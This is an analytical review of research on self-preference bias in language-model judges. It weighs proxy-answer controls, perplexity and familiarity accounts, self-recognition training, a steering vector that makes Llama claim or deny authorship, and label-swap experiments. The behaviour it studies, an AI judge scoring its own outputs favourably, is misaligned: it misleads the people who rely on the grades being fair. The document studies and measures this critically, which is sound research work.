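On the same test, Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers 18.7% of its votes, compared with about 31% for other models' wrong answers, a surplus of −12.6 points. Qwen's surplus was positive against all seven rivals, and Llama's was negative against all seven.

In the table below, the figures for proxy responses are the votes for the judge's own losing answers minus the surplus.

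| Judge | Questions | Votes for own losing answers | Votes for proxy responses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AlpacaEval | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
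| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The smallest Qwen model resembles the coin-tosser. Its DBG score of 41.7 made it look extremely biased, but it split its votes almost evenly whether the losing answer was its own or another model's. Qwen2.5-14B looked nearly fair, with a DBG score of 2.1, yet it favoured its own losing answers by 9.2 points. Both comparisons used the same rival, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The earlier finding that small models are the most biased seems to be largely a result of their poor judging.

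After 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control. It isn't obvious what this is a percentage of, because they make three different claims about the complementary figure, 89.6%. Their introduction attributes that share to the judges' uncertainty. Their abstract connects the figure with the results that remain significant. In a summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they say that the mark of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

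Their main table supports the introduction. It lists how much the control reduces the original figure for each combination of judge and dataset, and the plain average of these reductions is 89.6%, excluding the news summaries. The average mixes judges with a large surplus and judges with a negative one, so it doesn't mean that a typical judge keeps a tenth of its bias. Of the 54 combinations, 28 have a surplus that is significant at the 5% level, when about three would be expected by chance alone. Another 21 have a surplus of zero or less. Among the 28, the surplus averages about a quarter of the original figure, though selecting only significant results makes this average somewhat too high.

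The paper's text and table disagree elsewhere too. For Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, the text gives a fall from 49% to 3.2%, but the table shows a fall from 39.1% to 6.8%. The text also puts the number of MATH500 judges with a surplus at or below zero at five, but the table shows seven. The table is more reliable, because its rows reproduce most of the paper's reported averages.

A surplus remains more often on some tasks than on others. It is significant in all six combinations for translation and truthfulness, in five of eight for AlpacaEval, and in seven of 11 for both MMLU and MBPP+. On MATH500, only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B keep a significant surplus, with just 24 and 20 wrong answers listed for them. Larger judges keep a surplus more often than smaller ones, which partly supports what Chen, Wei and colleagues found. But with so few wrong answers, a result against a single rival can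 mislead. On MATH500, Gemma-2-27B had a surplus of 23.6 points against one rival and −36.1 against another, and its overall surplus was 1.4.

On the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed the reverse of favouritism, although Panickssery and colleagues reported self-preference for both on this task. With the control, GPT-4 had a surplus of −17.8 points on CNN/DailyMail articles and −22.8 on XSum, and GPT-3.5 had −22.2 and −19.8. Both voted for their own losing summaries about half the time and for other models' losing summaries about 70% of the time, so their votes for their own losing summaries aren't evidence that authorship mattered. Whether the two models are really harsher on themselves depends on how good the other summaries were.

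### Are the proxy responses equally good?

A proxy response matches the judge's answer only in that both lose to the same rival. An answer can lose narrowly or badly, and a wrong solution can be a plausible slip or nonsense. For the news summaries, the proxies for GPT-4 came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all later models. If their losing summaries were closer to winning than GPT-4's were, a fair judge would have voted for them more often, and GPT-4 would have had a negative surplus even with no bias against its own summaries.

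Unequal proxies could also explain why large judges have a surplus and small ones don't. Most of the models that could stand in for Llama-3.2-3B are stronger than it is, and their wrong answers are probably better written, which would lower its surplus. Qwen2.5-72B's surplus would be raised because most of its possible stand-ins are weaker. This would happen even if authorship had no effect on either judge's choices.

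Roytburg and colleagues reply that the matching limits this problem. A much stronger model fails fewer of the questions that the judge failed, so it supplies fewer proxies. They also compared how often each judge's answers win with how often its proxies' answers win. The two rates were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the models are similar in overall ability, but weaker evidence about the particular wrong answers that the judge compared.

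They also repeated the analysis for the three sets with answer keys, using only the two proxy models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over the three sets, the surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B (standard error 3.8), from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B (standard error 3.9), and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B (standard error 3.2). Only Qwen2.5-72B's surplus stayed about two standard errors above zero. Roytburg and colleagues regard these results as consistent with their main ones. All three surpluses did stay positive, but two fell by more than half, and the check is too imprecise to rule out that unequal ability inflates the surplus.

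A judge might also favour other models from its own family, which would raise its votes for proxies from that family and hide some of the surplus. Roytburg and colleagues found that removing proxies from the same provider made little difference.

On open-ended tasks, the gold judges decide which answers count as losing, and they disagree with one another fairly often. Their pairwise agreement was between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some losing answers must therefore be at least as good as the rival's, and a vote for one of them isn't an error. This affects the judge's own answers and the proxies alike, so it cancels unless the gold judges underrate the judge's answers in particular. For example, if the gold judges mark down Gemma's style and Gemma doesn't, Gemma will seem to favour its own bad answers on AlpacaEval when it only differs from them about style.

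Roytburg and colleagues add an argument based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a vote is. A vote split 50–50 has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, and a vote of 100% has none. They found that judges that were uncertain about their own losing answers were similarly uncertain about proxies, with a correlation of 0.85, and they take this as a sign that narcissism doesn't drive the uncertainty. This is weak evidence against favouritism because entropy ignores which way a vote leans. A judge that votes 80% for its own wrong answers and 20% for other models' wrong answers has an entropy of about 0.72 bits in both cases, yet it favours its own by 60 points.

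### Does the judge simply believe its own answer?

A judge that answered C when the right answer was B may still treat C as correct when it grades. It will then vote for its own text because that text gives C. If the proxy answered D, the judge has no such reason to vote for it, and a surplus of votes for its own text appears. The judge would have favoured another model's C answer just as much. The surplus would then come from repeating the same factual error, which requires neither a self-model nor a preference for its own work.

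Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only the proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Both texts now say C and differ only in how they argue for it, so the judge's belief in C should help both equally. Of the 11 judges, three still had a positive surplus, averaged over the three sets with answer keys:

| Judge | Surplus, all proxies | Surplus, same wrong answer | Standard error |
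|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 | +13.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 | +11.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 | +7.9 | 2.5 |

The standard errors are for the same-answer results. For these three judges the surplus is well above zero, so belief in the answer can't fully explain it. That belief may partly explain the surplus for Qwen2.5-72B, which shrank by more than a third. The other eight judges had surpluses between −0.1 and −9.1 points. With all proxies included, three of those eight were slightly above zero.

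These averages come from an appendix, and for some judges they don't match the main table. Gemma-2-27B, for example, has a small positive surplus on each of the three sets in the main table but averages −6.8 in the appendix. It is also unclear when two computer programs count as the same wrong answer. The check is therefore more useful for showing which judges keep a surplus than how large it is.

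On average, Llama-3.3-70B and the two Qwen judges gave more votes to their own version of a wrong answer than to another model's version of the same answer. The two versions still differed in reasoning, layout and wording. Any of these differences, including more familiar wording, could make a judge's own explanation more convincing to it, even if it didn't recognise the text as its own.

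## With authorship hidden, does the judge respond to familiar text or to its own authorship?

Three large judges still favoured their own version of a wrong answer after the controls for quality and shared belief. A judge might do this because the wording is familiar, in which case it should also favour the same wording from any other author. Or it might score the text higher because it recognises the text as its own. With the authors' names hidden, it can recognise its own work only from the text itself.

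### How familiar is a text?

Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a text is to a given model. As a model reads, it assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_T$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Perplexity is the $T$th root of 1 divided by the product of the probabilities of a text's $T$ tokens. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's uncertainty at each step was about the same as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. If the last token's probability were 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be 20.

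Perplexity also depends on what the model reads before the text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared models' summaries of BBC articles with human ones. When Llama-3.1-8B read each summary after the prompt that asks for one, a randomly chosen summary of its own had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen human one 99.2% of the time. Without the prompt, the figure was 47.9%, about chance. For Ministral-3-8B without the prompt, it was 32.3%, so the human summaries usually had the lower perplexity. A model's own text is therefore not always the most familiar to it, but it tends to be when the model also sees the article or question, as a judge normally does.

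### Familiar text by other authors

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether judges favour familiar text whoever wrote it. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, and had eight of the models on the site act as judges. They measured self-favouritism as how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its own answer, minus how often it agreed with people who preferred the other model's. GPT-4 had the largest gap, 0.52, agreeing with 94.5% of the human verdicts in its favour and 42.5% of those against it. Some of this gap may be real disagreement about quality, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, and many of its 278 losses may have been close calls.

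For the perplexity test, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and counted the votes in each group. At least four of the six judges tested (two Vicuna models, Koala and an Open Assistant model) clearly favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and did so more strongly than people did. The comparison with people matters because familiar text may also be better text. Clear, ordinary phrasing has low perplexity, and human readers like it too.

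Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. If authorship mattered in its own right, a judge should vote for an answer more often when it wrote that answer than when another model wrote an equally familiar one. Authorship made no significant difference for the same four judges. The researchers conclude that the bias is essentially towards low perplexity, and that judges favour their own text because it usually has low perplexity.

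That conclusion fits the artifact reading well, but the test left out GPT-4, the judge whose behaviour most needed explaining, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities from it or from GPT-3.5. They added several newer Llama models, which all favoured familiar text more than people did. But the collection had no human verdicts on answers by those models, so the added tests couldn't compare a judge's own text with anyone else's.

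The Open Assistant model also fits the familiarity explanation poorly. It strongly favoured familiar answers, yet its self-favouritism score was negative, meaning that it underrated its own answers relative to people's judgements. If familiarity were the only influence, it should have overrated them, unless its own answers were unusually unfamiliar to it. Some other feature of its answers may have counted against them.

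### Equally familiar text by different authors

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference that familiarity doesn't fully explain. Their judges are given one answer and one criterion, and mark whether the answer meets it. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion is a test that a program passes or fails, so running the program shows whether the judge is right. IFEval's criteria are instructions such as "no commas", which can also be checked automatically. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with criteria that people wrote, and the judge's marks are compared with the majority vote of five models.

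Pombal and colleagues look only at criteria that an answer fails. They divide the share that a judge wrongly marks as met in its own answers by the average share for models outside its family, so a ratio of 1 means no self-favouritism. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own programs failed and an average of 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs failed, a ratio of about 20. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 17% of the criteria its own answers failed and 24% of those that other models' answers failed, a ratio of 0.71, so it was stricter with its own answers.

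A strong model's rare mistakes may be harder to spot than a weak model's frequent ones. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups they list and fell to zero in the easiest. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from the same company, had a ratio of 6.0 overall but 1.1 among the hardest answers, with higher ratios in the easier groups. The difficulty of the mistakes seems to explain some of the surplus, more for GPT-oss-120B than for GPT-5.

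For nine judges whose open weights let anyone compute their probabilities, the researchers also sorted all answers into quarters by perplexity. A judge's own answers rarely fall outside the most familiar quarter, the one with the lowest perplexity, so only that quarter allows a reliable comparison. In another test, the researchers asked each judge whether it had written each answer, then calculated the ratio separately for the answers it identified as its own and those it didn't.

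| Questions | Most familiar quarter | Own answers it claimed | Own answers it didn't claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On LiveCodeBench, a clear surplus remains among familiar texts, though the estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 1.10 to 2.61). On HealthBench the surplus is tiny, and on IFEval there is none. The familiar band is wide, covering a quarter of all answers, so the judge's own answers may still be more familiar than the others within it. This alone could leave a small surplus. GPT-5, which has the largest ratio, is missing from this test for the same reason that GPT-4 is missing from Wataoka and colleagues' test.

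The columns on recognition suggest that recognising a text raises its score, but they don't establish it. On LiveCodeBench, judges wrongly passed a larger share of failed tests in their own programs than in unrelated models' programs when they claimed the programs, and a smaller share when they didn't. But these ratios pool nine judges, so the gap could come from differences between judges if those that claim many texts also have high ratios. A judge might also claim a program because it looks correct, and pass it for the same reason. On HealthBench, the answers that judges claimed had almost no surplus.

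GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed GPT-5's failed tests more often than its own, which also counts against authorship as the whole explanation. The rate was 8.95 times that for unrelated models with GPT-5's tests, and 5.97 times with its own. GPT-5's failures are subtle, which probably explains some of this, and models from one company may share the same misunderstandings.

### What perplexity misses

Work on a different bias shows how a judge can respond to a feature of the text beyond its perplexity. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges compare an English answer with one in another language. Most judges favoured English, which might simply reflect a preference for low perplexity, since English is usually more familiar to them.

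Zhou and colleagues fitted two equations to the votes. One predicts the vote from the difference in perplexity alone. The other adds a term for the language:

$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\Delta\mathrm{ppl}+\sum_{n}\gamma_n\,\mathbb{1}(l=n)$$

Here $y$ is how strongly the judge favours the first answer, $\Delta\mathrm{ppl}$ is the difference in log perplexity, and $\gamma_n$ is the extra effect of language pair $n$. Adding the $\gamma_n$ terms improved the prediction, most of all for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. They would not have improved it if perplexity explained everything, because $\gamma_n$ would then be the same for every pair. The correlation between perplexity and votes was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

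Zhou and colleagues didn't test authorship, but their equation could be used to test it by replacing the language terms with a single term for whether the judge wrote the answer. They warn that errors in measuring perplexity can make the added terms look more important than they are. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's usual style and counted only the words that carried the answer, but some noise remained. Such errors could also inflate the surplus that Pombal and colleagues found among familiar texts.

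Matching texts on perplexity can also hide a real effect of authorship. Suppose a judge recognises its own answers by their familiarity and scores them higher because they are its own. Among equally familiar texts, it can't tell which ones it wrote, so its favouritism disappears. A judge that favoured only familiar wording would produce the same data. Panickssery and colleagues make this point about length. If a model recognises its own text by its length, then length is how recognition works and shouldn't count as a rival explanation. To separate the two accounts, researchers have to change the judge's ability to recognise its own text.

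### Training a model to recognise itself

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether models could recognise their own summaries of news articles. They first showed models two summaries of an article and asked which one the model had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the alternatives came from two other models and from people. Llama 2 could reliably tell its summaries only from human ones. Recognition was harder when models saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 then denied writing almost every summary, and gave "yes" an average probability of 0.039 for its own summaries but 0.195 for Llama 2's.

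Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries more accurately. Each training example contained an article and two numbered summaries, one of them by the model itself, and the correct response was the number of the model's own summary. With examples from 500 articles, both models became more than 90% accurate. The researchers trained other versions on only two or ten examples. They then asked every version which summaries were better, using 500 articles that were not used in training.

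The versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, and the relationship was nearly linear. It held when the models were trained on one collection of news articles and tested on the other. The claim that models favour their own text because they recognise it comes from this result.

Two checks support the claim. When judges compared summaries from before and after training, they gave the newer ones an average score of 0.46, slightly below even. This is evidence against the possibility that training improved the summaries, making them easier to recognise and more deserving of votes. Some versions were also trained on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, answering "1" every time, or answering at random. These versions fell on the same line as the others.

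The second check is harder to interpret. If recognition drives favouritism, any training that happens to change recognition should also change favouritism, and the versions with unrelated training should lie on the line. But they should also lie on it if every kind of training changes something else that affects both scores.

### More recognition or more confidence?

A change in the model's confidence could explain why both scores change. Both are average probabilities, so they can change when a model becomes surer of its answers, even if the answers stay the same. In an invented example with ten pairs of summaries, a model gives its own summary a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 in each pair before training. After training, it favours the same summary in each pair but gives its own a probability of 0.95 or 0.05.

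| Question to the model | Pairs where it leans to its own summary | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which did you write? | 7 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Which is better? | 6 of 10 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

If a model becomes more confident, its self-recognition and self-preference scores can rise together without any verdict changing. Panickssery and colleagues found that training made the models more confident. On a plot of the two scores for each pair, the points moved towards the middle and towards the corners, where both scores are near 0 or near 1.

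Greater confidence can't account for everything, because accuracy above 90% means that the models changed many of their answers about authorship. But greater confidence could still explain part of the rise in favouritism, and counting the verdicts about quality that changed would show how much.

Training might also have taught the model a simpler habit. The authorship and quality questions have nearly the same layout, and both ask for "1" or "2". A model that has learned to answer with the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which summary is better. Its favouritism would then depend on recognition but wouldn't reflect a preference for its own text.

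Correlations across individual summaries don't settle the question either. Panickssery and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare how confidently a model identified each summary as its own with how strongly it favoured that summary. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On XSum articles, GPT-3.5's correlation rose from 0.41 before training to 0.74 after training on the same kind of article, while Llama 2's fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

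Llama 2's starting figure was high even though, at that point, it could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The qualities that led it to claim a summary as its own must have been much the same as those that led it to rate a summary higher, and they weren't reliable signs of its authorship. A judge can therefore show a strong link between claiming and favouring text without recognising its own work.

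Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the causal claim without fully validating it. They also claim that models which are generally better at recognising their own text favour themselves more, which doesn't imply that recognising a particular summary raises its score. On these same news summaries, the later control with other models' losing texts turned the surplus negative for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so it is uncertain how much favouritism there was to explain.

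### A direction that means "I wrote this"

Researchers with access to a model's internal state can change whether it treats a text as its own, without any training. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) did this with a small chat model in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the work on news summaries.) Inside a model, each token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates. Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs of texts in which Llama had correctly identified its own text and the human one. They subtracted the average activations for the human texts from the average for Llama's texts. The result is a vector, a direction along which the internal state differs between "mine" and "not mine". They removed the parts of the vector associated with merely outputting "A", "yes"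 or "I".

Adding the vector at a middle layer as the model was about to answer made the model claim it had written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. In one example, the model with the added vector said it had written a news report about election lawsuits. Removing the vector entirely cut claims of authorship by 50–60%, from about half of the texts to under 30%. Removing it didn't affect answers to unrelated questions, so the vector doesn't just represent a tendency to agree. When Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector only to the tokens of a text, the model mistook that text for its own.

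These experiments show that the model uses an internal state when it says who wrote a text, but it is less clear whether that state means "mine". The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. Developers train chat models to write in the first style and avoid much of the second, so the vector might instead represent "sounds like an assistant".

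Llama's mistakes also suggest that it recognises a kind of writing that many chat models share. It often wrote longer texts than other authors and used length as a clue. When all texts were cut to the same length, it could still tell its own writing from human writing, but it lost most or all of its ability to tell its own writing from that of other AI models.

The vector does more than register style, though. In the early layers, activity along it depends on features of the text, both in the chat model and in the base model, which hasn't had the training that turns it into a chat assistant. Around layers 14 to 16, the activity becomes closely linked to whether the model claims the text, but only in the chat model. Adding the vector also led the model to use itself as an example in open-ended answers. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the early layers detect style and the middle layers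 turn this into a decision about "self" or "me". On that account, both descriptions are partly right, because the model detects assistant-like text and takes it to be its own.

The study also bears on the familiarity account. Llama's own texts had lower perplexity than the human texts in 99% of pairs from one of the four collections and 80% from another. Llama would have been more accurate in most comparisons if it had always picked the more familiar (lower-perplexity) text as its own. But the correlation between its answers and perplexity was never above 0.16, so its claims of authorship were largely unrelated to familiarity. The experiments measured these claims, not quality scores, so they do not show whether Llama relies on perplexity when it grades.

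### Which texts do models claim?

Larger and newer models don't necessarily recognise their own work. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all the texts.

The models correctly answered whether they had written a text 82.1% of the time for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones. A model that always said "no" would have scored 90%, because nine in ten texts came from other models. But a model can score below 90% and still have some ability to recognise its own texts. For example, a model that claims 40% of its own texts and 20% of the others is twice as likely to claim its own, yet its accuracy is only 76%.

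The other task, which doesn't have this problem, asked the models to pick the author from a list of all ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. They attributed 94.0% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of them. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right only about its own texts.

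The models' written reasoning suggests why. They associated good writing with GPT and Claude, and assumed that other models would write less well. A model that rates a text highly may therefore infer that a famous model wrote it, and a GPT model may conclude that the text is its own. It would then claim the texts it favours because it had already judged them to be good, which is the reverse of the order that Panickssery and colleagues proposed.

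Both tasks also measure more than the ability to recognise text. GPT-5 answered "no" for one text because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which is a policy about what to say. For another, it ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the grounds that GPT-5 had not yet been released. A model can't pick itself from a list of names unless it knows which name is its own.

The better self-recognition results came from easier tests. GPT-4 scored 73.5% when choosing between two summaries side by side, often with a human summary as the alternative. Bai and colleagues showed one text at a time, and all the texts came from recent chat models. Llama 3 had difficulty telling its own texts from other models' texts, which suggests that the source of the other texts matters a great deal.

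A model may also contain information about authorship that it doesn't use when it answers. Ardoin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it read short BBC summaries. Without seeing the original prompt, the classifier ranked the model's own summaries above human ones 99.2% of the time. When Ackerman and Panickssery tested an earlier version of Llama on similar BBC summaries, its written answers were right only 61.0% of the time.

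The classifier shows that the information is available, but it learned from labelled examples, and the model itself may never use that information when it writes or grades. The comparison text was also human-written, so the classifier could have learned to detect machine writing in general. Ardoin and colleagues distinguished copies of the same model, but only after adding a different artificial signal to each copy's activations while it wrote. This marks text so that others can trace it, and provides little evidence about whether an ordinary model can recognise its own writing.

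### Changing the wording or changing the belief

A more direct test is to reword a judge's text until the judge no longer recognises it, and see whether the favouritism falls. Panickssery and colleagues proposed this as a way to find out whether recognising a particular text raises its score. A fall would be hard to interpret on its own, because a paraphrase also changes the perplexity and perhaps the quality. Researchers would need several paraphrases that separate these changes, as in this invented example:

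| Version of the judge's text | Judge claims it | Perplexity | Votes if only familiarity matters | Votes if only recognition matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 6 | 70% | 70% |
| Paraphrase A | 50% | 12 | 58% | 58% |
| Paraphrase B | 50% | 6 | 70% | 58% |
| Paraphrase C | 75% | 12 | 58% | 70% |

Paraphrase A lowers recognition and familiarity together, so both accounts predict the same result. Only B and C can distinguish between the accounts, and people would have to confirm that all four versions are equally good.

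Rewording may not remove the signs of authorship either. Ardoin and colleagues ran texts that carried their artificial signal through an automatic paraphraser, and their detector could still tell most of them from human text. When they paraphrased the human texts as well, the detector did slightly worse, because those now looked more like machine writing. Researchers therefore have to measure recognition after the rewording. The choice of paraphraser also matters, because a judge that rewrites its rival's answer puts the rival's ideas into its own words.

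Ackerman and Panickssery's vector offers a way around these problems because it can make a model take a text as its own without changing the wording. A researcher could add the vector to another model's answer while the judge grades that answer. Better wording couldn't explain a higher score, but the vector might also make the text seem friendlier, given what activates it, so the researcher should repeat the test with a friendliness vector unrelated to authorship. If only the authorship vector raises the score, the judge's belief that it wrote the text is the likely cause.

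### What would recognition show about a self-model?

Accurate recognition doesn't require a self-model. A separate classifier can learn to spot Llama's writing, and a judge might recognise its own writing in the same way. GPT-4.1, for example, could learn that a certain style belongs to GPT-4.1 without connecting that name with itself. Ackerman and Panickssery's evidence goes further because their vector changes the model's first-person claims about authorship and, in some open-ended answers, about itself. This is reasonable evidence of a self-model in the modest sense of a representation of itself that changes its outputs, but it doesn't show that the representation affects grades.

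Poor recognition doesn't rule out a self-model either, because a judge, like Heimson, can act on a mistaken belief about itself. If a judge takes all polished, assistant-like text to be its own and scores it higher for that reason, its self-model also raises the scores of other models' texts. A study that counts only extra votes for the judge's actual text would miss much of this effect, and its results might even suggest that authorship is irrelevant. Researchers therefore need to record which texts the judge believes it wrote, or supply that belief by labelling the texts.

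## What changes when the judge is told who wrote the text?

Labelling the texts rules out quality and familiar wording as reasons for a change in score, because the text itself stays the same.

### Swapping the names

Panickssery and colleagues tested this by adding the source in brackets after each of the two news summaries, as in "(GPT-4's summary)". They then repeated the comparison with the labels swapped. The table gives the average probability that the judge votes for the summary it actually wrote.

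| Judge | Articles | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSum | 0.705 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.912 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSum | 0.582 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.431 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2 | XSum | 0.511 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSum articles, swapping the labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reverse their choices and favour the rival's summary, which now carried their own name. On CNN/DailyMail articles, GPT-4 still chose its own summaries after the swap, and GPT-3.5 still chose its rivals'.

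A judge's scores with correct and swapped labels would add up to 1 if it followed only the labels, and would be equal if it followed only the text. GPT-4's scores on XSum add up to 1.05, so it mostly followed the labels there. On CNN/DailyMail they are almost equal, so it mostly followed the text. A label can't raise a score of 0.94 by much, but this is only part of the explanation, because the swap also cut GPT-4's odds of choosing its own summary by a factor of nearly six on XSum and only about two on CNN/DailyMail. The CNN/DailyMail summaries ran to three or four lines, while the XSum ones were single sentences, so the longer texts may have given the judge more information.

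Llama 2 split its votes evenly when the summaries had no labels, but chose its own at least 82% of the time when they did, whether the labels were true or false. Adding a label can evidently change a judge's votes for reasons unrelated to what the label means.

### Names carry reputations

The label "(GPT-4's summary)" also names a famous model, so any judge might treat it as evidence of quality, as a wine taster might treat a vineyard's name.

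Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, in which three commercial models judged blog posts written by language models. The judges saw each post with no name, with the true author's name, or with one of two false names. Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's name lowered them. Claude therefore appeared to favour itself and Gemini to be biased against itself, but both might simply have associated Claude with better writing.

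A researcher would have to compare the judges to find self-favouritism in such data. If, for example, Claude's name adds 0.5 points when other models judge and 0.8 when Claude judges, only the extra 0.3 could be self-favouritism.

Labels can affect scores even when nobody's reputation is involved. According to Chae and colleagues, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) found that judge models favour work labelled as an expert's most, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges attend more closely to the authorship label than to the content.

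### Story ingredients instead of prose

Chae and colleagues used the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model" instead of model names. They gave ten models the same list of 200 story constraints, each a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The same models then judged the resulting 300 sets. The models didn't write stories, so a judge couldn't favour its own phrasing.

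The models' choices were still recognisable. Two sets by GPT-5.5 shared about 11 of their 20 constraints on average, whereas random choice would give about two. A simple program that guessed each set's author from the five most similar sets was right 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It identified all 30 of GPT-5.5's sets but only three of Mistral Large 3's.

In the blind experiment, the judges scored every set three times without labels. They used a scale of one to seven for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how far the constraints depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether the story has a point worth telling). Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi K2.6's sets among the best.

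To allow for quality and strictness, Chae and colleagues fitted this equation:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_S\cdot\text{self}+u_{\text{judge}}+v_{\text{selector}}+w_{\text{set}}$$

"Self" is 1 when the judge chose the set and 0 otherwise. The judge's strictness is $u$, the general quality of the selecting model's sets is $v$, and the quality of the particular set is $w$. For example, if a judge usually scores half a point below average and a model's sets usually score 0.8 above average, the equation predicts a score 0.3 above average. The own-text effect, $\beta_S$, is how much higher than such predictions judges score their own sets.

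With all ten judges, the own-text effect was +0.181. It fell to +0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06, when the researchers dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. These two judges barely distinguished between sets; for every quality, at least 81% of their scores were one of two neighbouring numbers.

Judges like these can create a false surplus in the same way as the coin-tossing judge. Suppose other judges give Mistral's sets low scores, while Mistral gives almost everything a 6. The equation then predicts that Mistral will score its own sets below 6, and when it doesn't, the difference counts as self-favouritism.

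The average effect can be near zero even if some judges favour their own text and others mark it down. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and let the effect vary between them, the estimate stayed at +0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41, more than twice the average. The blind experiment is therefore good evidence against an own-text effect that all judges share, but it doesn't show that each judge is neutral.

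Chae and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the familiarity account, since a judge's own sets should be the most familiar to it. I give this argument little weight, because Wataoka and colleagues' account is about familiar wording, and in this experiment every model chose from the same ready-made sentences. Familiar wording could still explain favouritism towards ordinary prose.

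### The same set under two labels

For the labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own sets with sets by other models that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind experiment. Each judge had 40 pairs. It scored every set under both labels, one set at a time, so half the labels were false. These are the average scores:

| Who chose the set | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
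|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

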